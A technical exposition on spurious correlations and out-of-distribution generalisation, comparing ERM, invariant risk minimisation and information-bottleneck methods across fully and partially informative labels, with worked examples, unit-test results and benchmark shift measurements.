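The assumption about annotators is least plausible when nobody labelled the data by looking at the input. A diagnosis in a patient's record may rest on blood tests, a biopsy or reported symptoms. An X-ray contains only some of that information, so the signs of disease in it leave the diagnosis uncertain, and other parts of the image may reduce that uncertainty. If staff use a portable machine for patients who are too ill to move, traces of that machine in the image help to predict the diagnosis even among patients whose lungs look the same. The invariant features are then partially informative, however carefully the doctors reached their diagnoses.

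Other labels are events that happen after the input is complete, such as a patient's return to hospital within a month. These events are always uncertain in advance, but that does not determine whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative. If the outcome depends only on the invariant features and chance, those features are fully informative, although predictions may be poor. They are partially informative if an unrecorded cause of the outcome is also reflected in other input features, as when a postcode might indicate whether a patient has relatives nearby who can help. The unrecorded cause corresponds to the random flip in the version of Colored MNIST where colour depends on the label after the flip.

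### Checking a new benchmark

The easiest first step is to check who or what produced the labels, what information they had, and whether the cue existed at the time. The MNIST digits were labelled before anyone coloured them, so the people who labelled them cannot have used colour. Such a history can rule out one way a cue might influence a label, but it cannot show that the invariant features left in the input are sufficient to determine the label. Written instructions are also weak evidence of what annotators did.

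The next step is to have new annotators relabel a sample with the cue hidden, for example by greying out everything outside the animal's outline. A second group should label the same pictures without the mask, because annotators disagree even when nothing is hidden. If the masked group matches the recorded labels clearly less often than the unmasked group, people were using something the mask removed. This may have been the cue or something harmless, such as a nearby object that showed the animal's size.

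High agreement under the mask is more useful. If the masked labels match the recorded ones on 99% of pictures, access to the cue can add at most one percentage point to the annotators' masked accuracy. However, the other 1% of pictures may all belong to one small group, so this bound does little to constrain worst-group accuracy.

The two groups can match the label equally often even when the cue is informative. People who sorted the original Colored MNIST images by digit would match the final label 75% of the time whether or not they saw the colour, since they would have no reason to use it. The 25% of labels that neither group matched would be a warning that the digit does not settle the label.

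The last step is to test whether the cue predicts the recorded label among inputs with the same invariant features. The labels that annotators gave the masked pictures can stand in for those features. For example, one can take the pictures from one location that annotators labelled as coyotes when masked, and check whether lighting predicts which of them are recorded as dogs in the dataset. Alternatively, one can train one model on masked pictures and another on masked pictures plus the cue, and compare them on held-out data from each environment.

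The comparison should use predicted probabilities as well as accuracy. If colour in Colored MNIST agreed with the final label only 70% of the time, the chance of label 1 given shape 1 would be 88% with colour 1 and 56% with colour 0. The best guess would be label 1 in both cases, so colour would not improve accuracy even though it is informative.

A positive result may only mean that the model reads the invariant features badly. Suppose shape settles the label, but a model misreads the shape 10% of the time, and colour independently agrees with the label 90% of the time. When the model's reading and the colour agree, the reading is right 99% of the time, and when they disagree it is right half the time. Colour helps predict the label here only because it corrects the model's mistakes about shape. A negative result covers only the environments tested. For example, the technicians' marks would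 have passed a test run only at hospital B.

Someone must also decide which features are invariant before applying the test. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe training data in which every image with label 0 has a red background and every image with label 1 has a blue one. Either the digit or the colour is enough to predict the label, so the data cannot show whether the task is to recognise digits or colours, though the history of how the labels were assigned can.

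Under a strict reading of the definition, a dataset belongs to the partially informative class if the background helps with even one kind of picture in one environment. Few real datasets would fall outside that class. For a real benchmark, estimating how much the cue adds, and for which inputs, is more useful than assigning the dataset to one of the two classes. This estimate matters in practice because the two classes call for different training objectives.

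### Noise added after the cue

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, try to cover both cases with one model. They assume that the invariant features predict the labels perfectly before noise flips a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. They argue that this model includes earlier set-ups in which a classifier based on invariant features is less than 100% accurate.

The paper allows for such a classifier, but its formal model adds label noise to a finished dataset, so the cue is related to the clean label and carries no information about which labels were flipped. The invariant features are therefore fully informative. The original Colored MNIST falls outside this model because its colours are assigned after the labels are flipped and follow the flipped labels. The order of these steps also changes which feature predicts the training labels better. If colour agreed with the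 clean label 90% of the time and noise then flipped 25% of the labels, colour would agree with the final label only 70% of the time, compared with 75% for shape.

What the account does explain is how label noise can push a model towards a cue that adds no information. A large enough model can fit its training data with either feature by memorising the exceptions. If it relies on invariant features, it has to memorise the fraction $\eta$ of examples with flipped labels. If it relies on a cue that agrees with the clean label with frequency $\gamma$, the fraction is $(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta$. The cue therefore costs more by

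$$(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta - \eta = (1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

This expression is the advantage of the invariant features in Qiao and Low's theorem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the advantage is 10% of the training set when there is no noise and 5% when $\eta = 0.25$. Qiao and Low assume that the invariant rule is more complex than the spurious one. The smaller advantage may no longer outweigh this extra complexity, in which case gradient descent favours the spurious cue.

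In one of Qiao and Low's Waterbirds experiments, ERM gave equal weight to each combination of bird and background. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4%. Full informativeness therefore does not protect a model trained on a finite sample, though noise can lower accuracy without making the model rely more on the background. They also doubt that their theorem's condition often holds in real data. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to learn than hair colour.

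### Graph benchmarks and changes of meaning

Researchers who classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules, use the distinction to describe how their data arise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, assume that a hidden factor $C$ produces an invariant part of each graph and a factor $S$ produces a spurious part. With noise terms left out, their two cases are

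$$\text{full:}\quad Y \leftarrow f(C), \quad S \leftarrow h(C, E) \qquad\qquad \text{partial:}\quad Y \leftarrow f(C), \quad S \leftarrow h(Y, E)$$

where $E$ is the environment. Read literally, these equations make $C$ fully informative in both cases, because the label is a function of $C$ and $S$ has nothing to add. An arrow from label to cue is not enough. There must also be noise between $C$ and the label, which then reaches $S$ through the label. If the original Colored MNIST had no flips, its colours would still follow the label, but shape would settle everything.

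Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, set the noise explicitly in a benchmark of "two-piece graphs". For each graph, they draw a label at random and join two subgraphs. The invariant subgraph fails to match the label with a fixed probability $\alpha$, and the spurious one with a probability $\beta_e$ that changes between environments. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta_e$ to 0.2 and 0.1 reproduces the agreement rates of Colored MNIST's training environments, while $\alpha = 0$ makes the invariant subgraph fully informative. Researchers cannot set $\alpha$ for real molecules, so they have to argue from the source of the labels whether the invariant features settle the label, as they do for photographs.

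Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, restate the distinction in terms of unique information, roughly the information a cue gives about the label that the invariant features do not. They prove that if the invariant features are fully informative, a cue has no unique information, so any information it gives about the label is redundant. But a cue can also have no unique information when the invariant features are only partially informative. In the version of Colored MNIST where colour follows the flip, shape is only partially informative, yet colour alone gives no information about the label and so has no unique information. Their framework uses a separate term, synergy, for information that appears only when two variables are combined, and a test for partial informativeness has to include it.

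Some later papers use the terms more narrowly. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) describes full informativeness as a complete and direct mapping from the invariant part to the label, which seems to rule out noise. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies tasks whose core features are perfectly informative in the training set, and notes that others have called these "perception" or "easy-to-learn" tasks. Results about such tasks do not necessarily apply to fully informative features with noisy labels.

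Ye and colleagues use "informative" in a different sense. They measure how far apart a feature's distributions are for two different labels, and take the smallest such distance over the environments. With total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and equally common labels, shape in the original Colored MNIST scores 0.5 and colour scores 0.6. The association between colour and label reverses in the test environment, but colour still scores 0.6 when that environment is included, because the measure ignores the direction of the association. Ye and colleagues use a separate measure, variation, to detect the reversal.

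## Choosing a training objective to match the labels

The right training objective depends on where the labels came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) detects a spurious cue by comparing environments. If colour helps predict the label even when shape is known, and helps more in one environment than in another, no single classifier that uses colour can be the best one in both. But if shape already determines the label, colour adds nothing in either environment, so IRM cannot detect it by comparing them.

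### How IRM works

Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which predicts the label from those features. They require $w$ to be the best classifier for those features in each training environment separately:

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ in each training environment } e$$

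Without the constraint, and with environments of equal size, this is ERM.

The constrained problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. A simpler objective penalises the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment, but this penalty is discontinuous at the solution. In the three-variable regression, where $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ an effect, suppose the representation multiplies $X_2$ by a small number $c$. The best classifier compensates with a very large coefficient, so the penalty grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. It drops to zero only at $c = 0$, so gradient descent cannot find that point.

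The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at $w = 1$, so that $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. It penalises the slope of the risk with respect to $w$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The slope is zero in an environment if rescaling the predictions would not lower the risk there. $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to average loss.

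The regression shows the penalty at work. Take the prediction $aX_1 + bX_2$ and two training environments, $s = 1$ and $s = 4$. Half the slope of the squared error is

$$s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2$$

This is zero at both values of $s$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. Always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of $2s$, and predicting $X_1$ gives $s$, so the risk term selects $X_1$. The rule that ERM would learn from the second environment alone, $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$, has a slope of 0 there but 0.96 in the first environment. With a single environment, the penalty would be zero along a curve of pairs $(a, b)$.

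Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, a linear representation that satisfies the constraint in every training environment also satisfies it in all other environments, provided the training environments are numerous and different enough. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden invariant features plus zero-mean noise independent of those features. The input is a linear mixture of the invariant features and others, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. The guarantee holds even if the invariant features don't fully determine the label and the test data contain feature values far outside the training range.

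On the original Colored MNIST, IRM was 70.8% accurate in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where the link between colour and label is reversed. In the same test environment, ERM was 17.1% accurate and a model trained on grey images was 73.0% accurate. This result was a large part of the case for IRM, but it has two limitations. Ahuja and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tuned IRM on data from the test environment. Shape also only partly predicts the label in that dataset, and when Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built the version in which shape fully determines the label, IRM did no better than ERM.

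### Labels that the invariant features settle

The failure follows from the definitions. If the invariant features are fully informative, the label's distribution given the whole input equals its distribution given those features, which is the same in every environment. The whole input, including the cue, therefore satisfies the invariant prediction constraint, so the constraint does not rule out using the cue.

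Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with two features that take the values 0 and 1. The invariant feature is a fair coin toss and equals the label. The spurious feature agrees with it with probability $p^e$, which is above one half and varies between environments. A classifier predicts label 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}\, x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\, x_{\text{spu}} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 (w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}})$$

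Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$ has zero training error in all environments. Take weights of 1 and 0.5, which put the threshold at 0.75:

| Invariant feature (and label) | Spurious feature | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 (never seen in training) | 2.5 | 1, which is wrong |

This classifier works only while the spurious feature stays between −0.5 and 1.5, a limit that cannot be detected in training. The classifier has zero error in every training environment, so it is optimal in each and satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding infinitely many environments of the same kind would not change that.

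That argument counts errors, whereas IRMv1 usually uses cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the predictions are. The penalty is still almost zero for a confident model that is always right in training, however much weight the model puts on the cue. For example, if we multiply each score's distance from the threshold by 40 and treat the result as log-odds, every training point lies at least 10 units on the correct side, and the slope that IRMv1 penalises is smaller than 0.0005 in every environment.

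### What support overlap can guarantee

Whether the leftover weight does harm depends on the feature values at test time. Ahuja and colleagues prove three results for linear classification. In their model, a linear boundary on hidden invariant features determines the label, and random noise flips a fixed fraction of labels.

In classification, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error if the invariant features can take new values in testing. The proof assumes that the training values are bounded and leave a gap on either side of the true boundary. A slightly tilted boundary through the same gap fits the training data equally well, but the two boundaries classify some inputs outside the training data differently. Regression avoids this problem because its labels are quantities, from which an algorithm can learn the slope of the relation and extrapolate, whereas a class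 label only shows which side of the boundary an input is on.

ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious values in the test data also occurred in training. They may keep some weight on the spurious cue, since the cue never changes a prediction.

If the invariant features take only values seen in training but the spurious features take new ones, both ERM and IRM fail. Only classifiers that put no weight on the spurious features succeed, and neither objective specifically selects for them.

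The second result implies that reversing a correlation in a benchmark is not enough to make a model fail if the invariant features determine the label and training covers every combination of feature values. In the two-feature example, a test set in which the cue always contradicts the label contains only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs occurred in training, so the classifier with weights 1 and 0.5 scores 100%. The theorem does not cover the case where each value appeared in training but some combination did not. For example, if no training photograph shows a cow on sand, a rule based on the background may fit the training data as well as one based on shape.

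Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated this in the dialogue that closes their paper. One student says ERM is especially useful when some available predictor has zero error, because zero training error is then a sensible goal. The student adds that this would require data from many environments.

### Why gradient descent keeps an unneeded cue

Waterbirds contains all four combinations of bird and background, and the bird's species determines the label, yet ERM still misclassified 40% of the worst group. The theorems describe the best classifier on unlimited data, so the explanation must lie in how training uses a finite sample. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found two mechanisms behind such failures by studying tasks that they made as easy as possible. In these tasks, a linear boundary on the invariant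 features separates the classes perfectly, the distribution of those features never changes, and the spurious cue takes two values and is independent of the invariant features within each class.

The first, geometric skew, concerns the size of the weights. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still classify every training point correctly by a set margin. In image data, fitting more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because larger samples contain more odd cases. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious cue for the majority of examples, where the cue agrees with the label, and the invariant features for the few where it does not.

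Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority from invariant features alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything that way. If the cue takes the values −1 and 1, its weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When $r$ is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then moves a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a point that had a margin of 1. As the minority grows, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit on the weight approaches zero.

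Statistical skew, the second mechanism, appears even when the max-margin classifier ignores the cue. If both features in the two-feature example are coded as −1 and 1, and the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, the invariant feature has a correlation of 1 with the label and the cue has a correlation of 0.8. All examples have about the same loss at the start of training, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to its feature's correlation with the label. Later steps reduce the cue's relative weight, but slowly, because the gradients shrink as the predictions become confident. The ratio of the cue's weight to the invariant feature's weight falls only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

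To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the cue agreed with the label for exactly half of the images. They duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data nevertheless relied more on the cue, for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

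Within these easy tasks, linear models do not rely on the cue once both skews are gone. On harder tasks, models can fail in other ways. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint that was uncorrelated with the label, and a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test photographs were greenish. Comparing labels with visible cues would not have revealed this problem in advance.

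### Adding an information bottleneck

If many classifiers fit equally well, one needs some reason to prefer those that ignore the cue. Ahuja and colleagues take theirs from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning representations that keep what predicts the label and compress everything else. They measure compression by entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record a representation's value. With $p^e = 0.9$, the two-feature example offers these choices:

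| Features kept | Entropy | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Invariant only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Spurious only | 1 bit | 10% |

The error-free representation that uses the fewest bits keeps only the invariant feature. Keeping the cue as well adds 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about whether it agrees with the invariant feature, without improving accuracy.

Entropy is awkward to minimise, so in practice the method penalises the variance of the model's output:

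$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big]$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM with a bottleneck, and a positive $\lambda$ gives IRM with a bottleneck. In the example, weights of 1 and 0 separate the closest scores of the two classes by 1, with a variance of 0.25. Weights in the ratio of 1 to 0.5 must be 2 and 1 to give the same separation, which raises the variance to 2.05.

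The penalty also speeds up the slow decay of the cue's weight. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that, with $p^e = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.58$, the ratio of the cue's weight to the invariant feature's falls below 0.001 with the penalty, while under ERM it is still at least 0.09 after the same training time.

Compression favours the cue in other tasks. Suppose there are two invariant features, each a fair coin toss, and the label indicates whether they differ, but noise flips it 25% of the time. The cue copies the noisy label with an error rate of 10% in one environment and 20% in another. Recording both invariant features takes two bits and predicts the label 75% of the time. The cue takes one bit and predicts it 80% to 90% of the time, so the bottleneck selects the cue. Recording only whether the invariant features differ would also take one bit, but would still be less accurate than the cue.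 IRM's constraint rules out the cue because the cue's error rate changes between environments. The constraint can detect reliance on the cue in this task because the invariant features are only partially informative.

A dataset may contain some cues that follow the invariant feature and others that follow the noisy label. The constraint removes only those that follow the noisy label, so the bottleneck is meant to remove the rest. The table gives the guarantees for linear models, assuming for classification that the invariant features take only values seen in training.

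| Task | Invariant features | Cue values in testing | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | fully informative | familiar, in familiar combinations | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Classification | fully informative | new | no | no | yes | yes |
| Classification | partially informative | familiar | no | yes | no | yes |
| Classification | partially informative | new | no | no | no | yes |
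| Regression | partially informative | any | no | yes | no | yes |

Each "yes" holds only under further conditions. For example, the proof for the second row requires the cue to be a linear function of the invariant features plus bounded noise. Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combined method to anyone who doesn't know which kind of task they have, because the last column has no failures.

Their image experiments support the general pattern more than the size of the promised benefit. On the original Colored MNIST, the bottleneck alone gave 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance, compared with 67.0% for IRM and 67.7% for the combination. On a ten-class version in which the digit is the label, ERM and IRM scored 60.3% and 61.5%, and both bottleneck methods scored 71.8%. A model trained without the colour correlation scored 99.0%, so the bottleneck recovered less than a third of the accuracy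 ERM had lost. The test images in this version have random colours. If those come from the same palette as the training colours, no cue value is new, and ERM's failure is the kind Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

COCO on colours is closer to the case where the theorems predict failure, because its test backgrounds have colours that never occurred in training. ERM with a bottleneck reached 31.7% there, compared with 22.7% for ERM, 18.5% for IRM and 25.1% for the combined method. The combined method did worse than ERM with a bottleneck, although Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the penalties on this dataset.

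Compression can also discard useful features, which these examples don't show. Suppose an animal's outline and its coat are each enough to determine the label. Keeping one takes less information than keeping both, but a model that relies only on the outline can't identify the animal when a bush hides it. *DivIL* (2025) calls this general problem over-invariance, and argues that strong invariance penalties can make a model lose useful invariant features along with the spurious ones.

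### The linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) designed the tests in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* to make a method's failure easy to interpret. Each input has five invariant and five spurious dimensions by default. In the test data, they shuffle the spurious features across examples, so only a model that ignores those features achieves the lowest error.

- **Example 1** is a larger version of the regression with three variables.
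- **Example 2** imitates cows and camels. The background matches the animal in 95% to 99% of training examples, and the animal's features are a hundred times smaller than the background's.
- **Example 3** is a classification task in which all the features shift with the label. The invariant ones shift slightly and always in the same direction, while the spurious ones shift further, in a direction that differs by environment.

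Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a rotation mixes the dimensions so that no method can succeed by selecting individual inputs. Ahuja and colleagues ran their methods on all six. The table shows their results for the unscrambled versions, as mean squared error for Example 1 and the fraction misclassified for the others. The last column gives the error of ERM trained on data in which the cue was already shuffled.

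| Problem | Training environments | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck | ERM, shuffled cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (partially informative) | 3 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Example 2 (fully informative) | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 (partially informative) | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
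| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The bottleneck succeeds most clearly on Example 2 with three environments, but this result doesn't test the theorem about unseen cue values, because shuffling creates no new backgrounds and the training data already include some cows on sand. Aubin and colleagues attribute the example's difficulty to the small scale of the animal's features. A model needs very large weights to use them, but gradient descent learns such weights slowly and most forms of regularisation discourage them. A penalty on the variance of the output does not have this drawback, since large weights on small features need not produce a large output.

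With six environments, the combined method's error on Example 2 rises from 0.00 to 0.43, while ERM with a bottleneck stays at 0.02. This undercuts the advice to use the combined method when in doubt. Tuning is a likely reason for the rise. Ahuja and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data from the training environments. The background is still a good cue in those environments, so low error there doesn't mean the model has stopped relying on it. The combined method also has two penalties to tune.

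On Example 3, all methods are close to guessing with three environments. With six, IRM's error is 0.14, compared with 0.33 for ERM, because the spurious features alone no longer separate the classes in all environments at once. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.18, but each figure is an average over 50 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Replications on unit tests and text

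Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, repeated Example 2 with three environments and found almost the same errors, 0.41 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM. Their results confirm the failure, but they did not test whether the bottleneck fixes it.

Their own method reached 0.00 without a bottleneck or an invariance penalty. It trains one network by ERM and assumes that this network will rely on the cue. It then resamples the data so that the first network's predictions no longer correlate with the label, and trains a second network on the result. Resampling can do harm if the first network has not learned the cue. On Colored MNIST with the 0.1 environment held out, the remaining two environments have opposite colour correlations, and the method's accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 49.9% for ERM.

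The bottleneck did poorly on Waterbirds, the one photographic dataset in that study. Li and Xie held out one combination of bird and background and tested on it. ERM scored 54.8%, IRM 48.8% and IRM with a bottleneck 48.5%. The support-overlap theorems do not settle what happens when a combination is missing from training, so this result does not contradict them, but it is some evidence against treating the combined method as a safe default.

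IRM has done much better on text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared it with ERM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created spurious cues by inserting a word determined by the label, by inserting a word influenced by a hidden variable that also influences the label, or by selecting examples in which an existing feature tends to agree with the label. When they reversed the cue in testing, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and cue type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with a cue determined by the label, accuracy was 11.7% with ERM and 67.2% with IRM. On in-distribution data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

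These results fit the theory because the text probably does not fully determine the labels. For the cues that depended on the label, Grunenwald and colleagues first flipped 20% of the labels at random, so the inserted word helps reveal which labels were flipped. With the hidden variable, the inserted word also carries information about the label that the rest of the text lacks. As they flipped more labels, ERM's accuracy on reversed data collapsed while IRM's changed little. They also trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which keeps the experiment close to the linear theory. It is an open question whether IRM would do as well if the whole language model were trained.

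The gain nearly disappeared when the cue had its own meaning. In film reviews with inserted actors' names, ERM scored 73.9% over all test conditions, while IRM scored 74.5% with $\lambda = 10$ and 70.4% with $\lambda = 100$. The larger penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names. It raised accuracy from 57.4% under ERM to 67.1% when the name pointed to the wrong sentiment, but lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

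### Setting the penalty without test data

The labels also affect how hard it is to choose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned every method on validation data from the training environments of the original Colored MNIST, all of them failed. IRM scored 16.5% in the test environment, the combined method 18.4% and ERM 17.2%. They failed because colour improves accuracy on the validation data too, so the setting with the best validation score is one where the model still uses colour.

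Li and Xie tuned by holding out each training environment in turn, and ERM, IRM and the combined method all scored 10.0%, the score a rule based on colour alone would get. Holding out an environment does not help here because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments.

In the ten-class version, where the digit fully determines the label, the combined method reached 71.8% when tuned on training-environment data and 71.9% when tuned on test-environment data. A model that ignores colour loses no validation accuracy there, so validation does not favour the wrong setting. But when the features are only partially informative, a good value of $\lambda$ always looks worse on data where the cue still predicts the label. Choosing it requires either at least some labelled data in which the cue has weakened or reversed, or a prior decision about how much in-distribution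 accuracy to give up.

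## Measuring which kind of shift a benchmark contains

IRM is one of dozens of training methods meant to do better than ERM in new environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under equal conditions, and none beat ERM by as much as one percentage point on average. The paper's software suite, DomainBed, gives every method the same networks, the same data augmentation and 20 random settings to choose from. It tests on each environment of a dataset in turn, after training on the others. The comparison covered seven image datasets and required training 45,900 networks.

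When tuned on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%. The best method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across environments, averaged 67.2%. ERM also beat earlier published results, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain these gains, and that some other methods might outperform ERM with the same changes.

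Some methods have since done better. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM, 83.5% for CORAL and 85.5% for Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across environments. The most consistent gains come from methods that do not try to learn invariant features. One of these, SWAD, averages a network's weights during training to find a flat minimum of the loss. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, reports that SWAD scored 72.9% over five datasets, compared with 69.6% for ERM. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) notes that ensembles and averages of separately trained networks also generally beat ERM, but they require training many models (18 in its experiments).

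Gains can also depend on how much of the network a method trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports improvements of 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets with a frozen pretrained network. Fine-tuning the whole network on PACS, with photographs held out, gave 95.0% for its method and 95.1% for ERM.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

One explanation for ERM's strong showing is that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench* (a different team from Ye, Xie and colleagues), distinguish two kinds. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $z$ a value of the features that are not invariant. Some values occur in only one of the two distributions, and these form the set $\mathcal{S}$. The values that occur in both form the set $\mathcal{T}$. Then

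$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12 \int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12 \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\, dz$$

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. On $\mathcal{S}$ either $p$ or $q$ is zero, so diversity shift is the average of two proportions: the share of training data with values that never occur in testing, and the share of test data with values that never occur in training. Correlation shift measures how much the label's distribution differs between training and testing for values that occur in both. Its square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution.

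Colored MNIST is simple enough to work out by hand. Take colour as the feature $z$. Red and green each make up half of the images in training and in testing, so no colour is new and $D_{\text{div}} = 0$. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data and 10% of the test data. For either colour, the sum over the two labels is therefore

$$|0.85 - 0.10| + |0.15 - 0.90| = 1.5$$

and the correlation shift is

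$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\left(0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5\right) = 0.75$$

With two equally common colours and two labels, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is just the change in the agreement rate.

### Estimating the shifts from images

Nobody has a list of the non-invariant features in photographs, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find them. The procedure needs labelled data from the test environment.

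1. Draw equally many examples from the training and test environments, with every class equally common in each.
2. Train a network to tell which environment an example came from. One part of it reduces the image to eight numbers, and another part predicts the environment from those numbers and the label.
3. Keep only the eight numbers. Estimate their density in each environment, and for each class within each environment, by placing a small Gaussian bump on every data point and adding the bumps up.
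4. Draw 10,000 feature values from the density of the pooled data. A value counts towards diversity shift if its density in either environment is below $10^{-12}$, and towards correlation shift if its density in both is above $5 \times 10^{-4}$.
5. Average the corresponding terms of the two formulas over the draws, weighting each draw to correct for how likely it was. Bayes' rule turns the densities for each class into $p(y \mid z)$ and $q(y \mid z)$.

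The label matters in step 2 because red and green are equally common in both environments of Colored MNIST, so colour alone can't show which environment an image came from. With the label, the rule "training if colour and label agree, testing if not" is right 87.5% of the time, so extracting colour helps the network tell the environments apart.

To check the procedure, Ye and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST with known shifts. When the true correlation shifts, calculated by the formula, were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, their estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. The estimates are in the right order, but the nonzero ones are 10% to 20% too low. When they made the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the diversity estimate rose to 0.93 and the correlation estimate stayed at 0.

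### Where the benchmarks fall

The table gives their estimates for nine datasets. The last column gives the formula's value for the known cue, calculated by hand from the published image counts with the training environments pooled.

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Correlation shift by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | artistic style | 0.81 | 0.00 | |
| OfficeHome | artistic style | 0.17 | 0.00 | |
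| Terra Incognita | camera location | 0.92 | 0.00 | |
| Camelyon17 | hospital that prepared the tissue slides | 1.07 | 0.00 | |
| DomainNet | artistic style | 0.43 | 0.08 | |
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| CelebA, modified | link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| NICO | link between scenery and animals or vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
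| ImageNet-V2 | a new sample of ImageNet's classes | 0.01 | 0.49 | |

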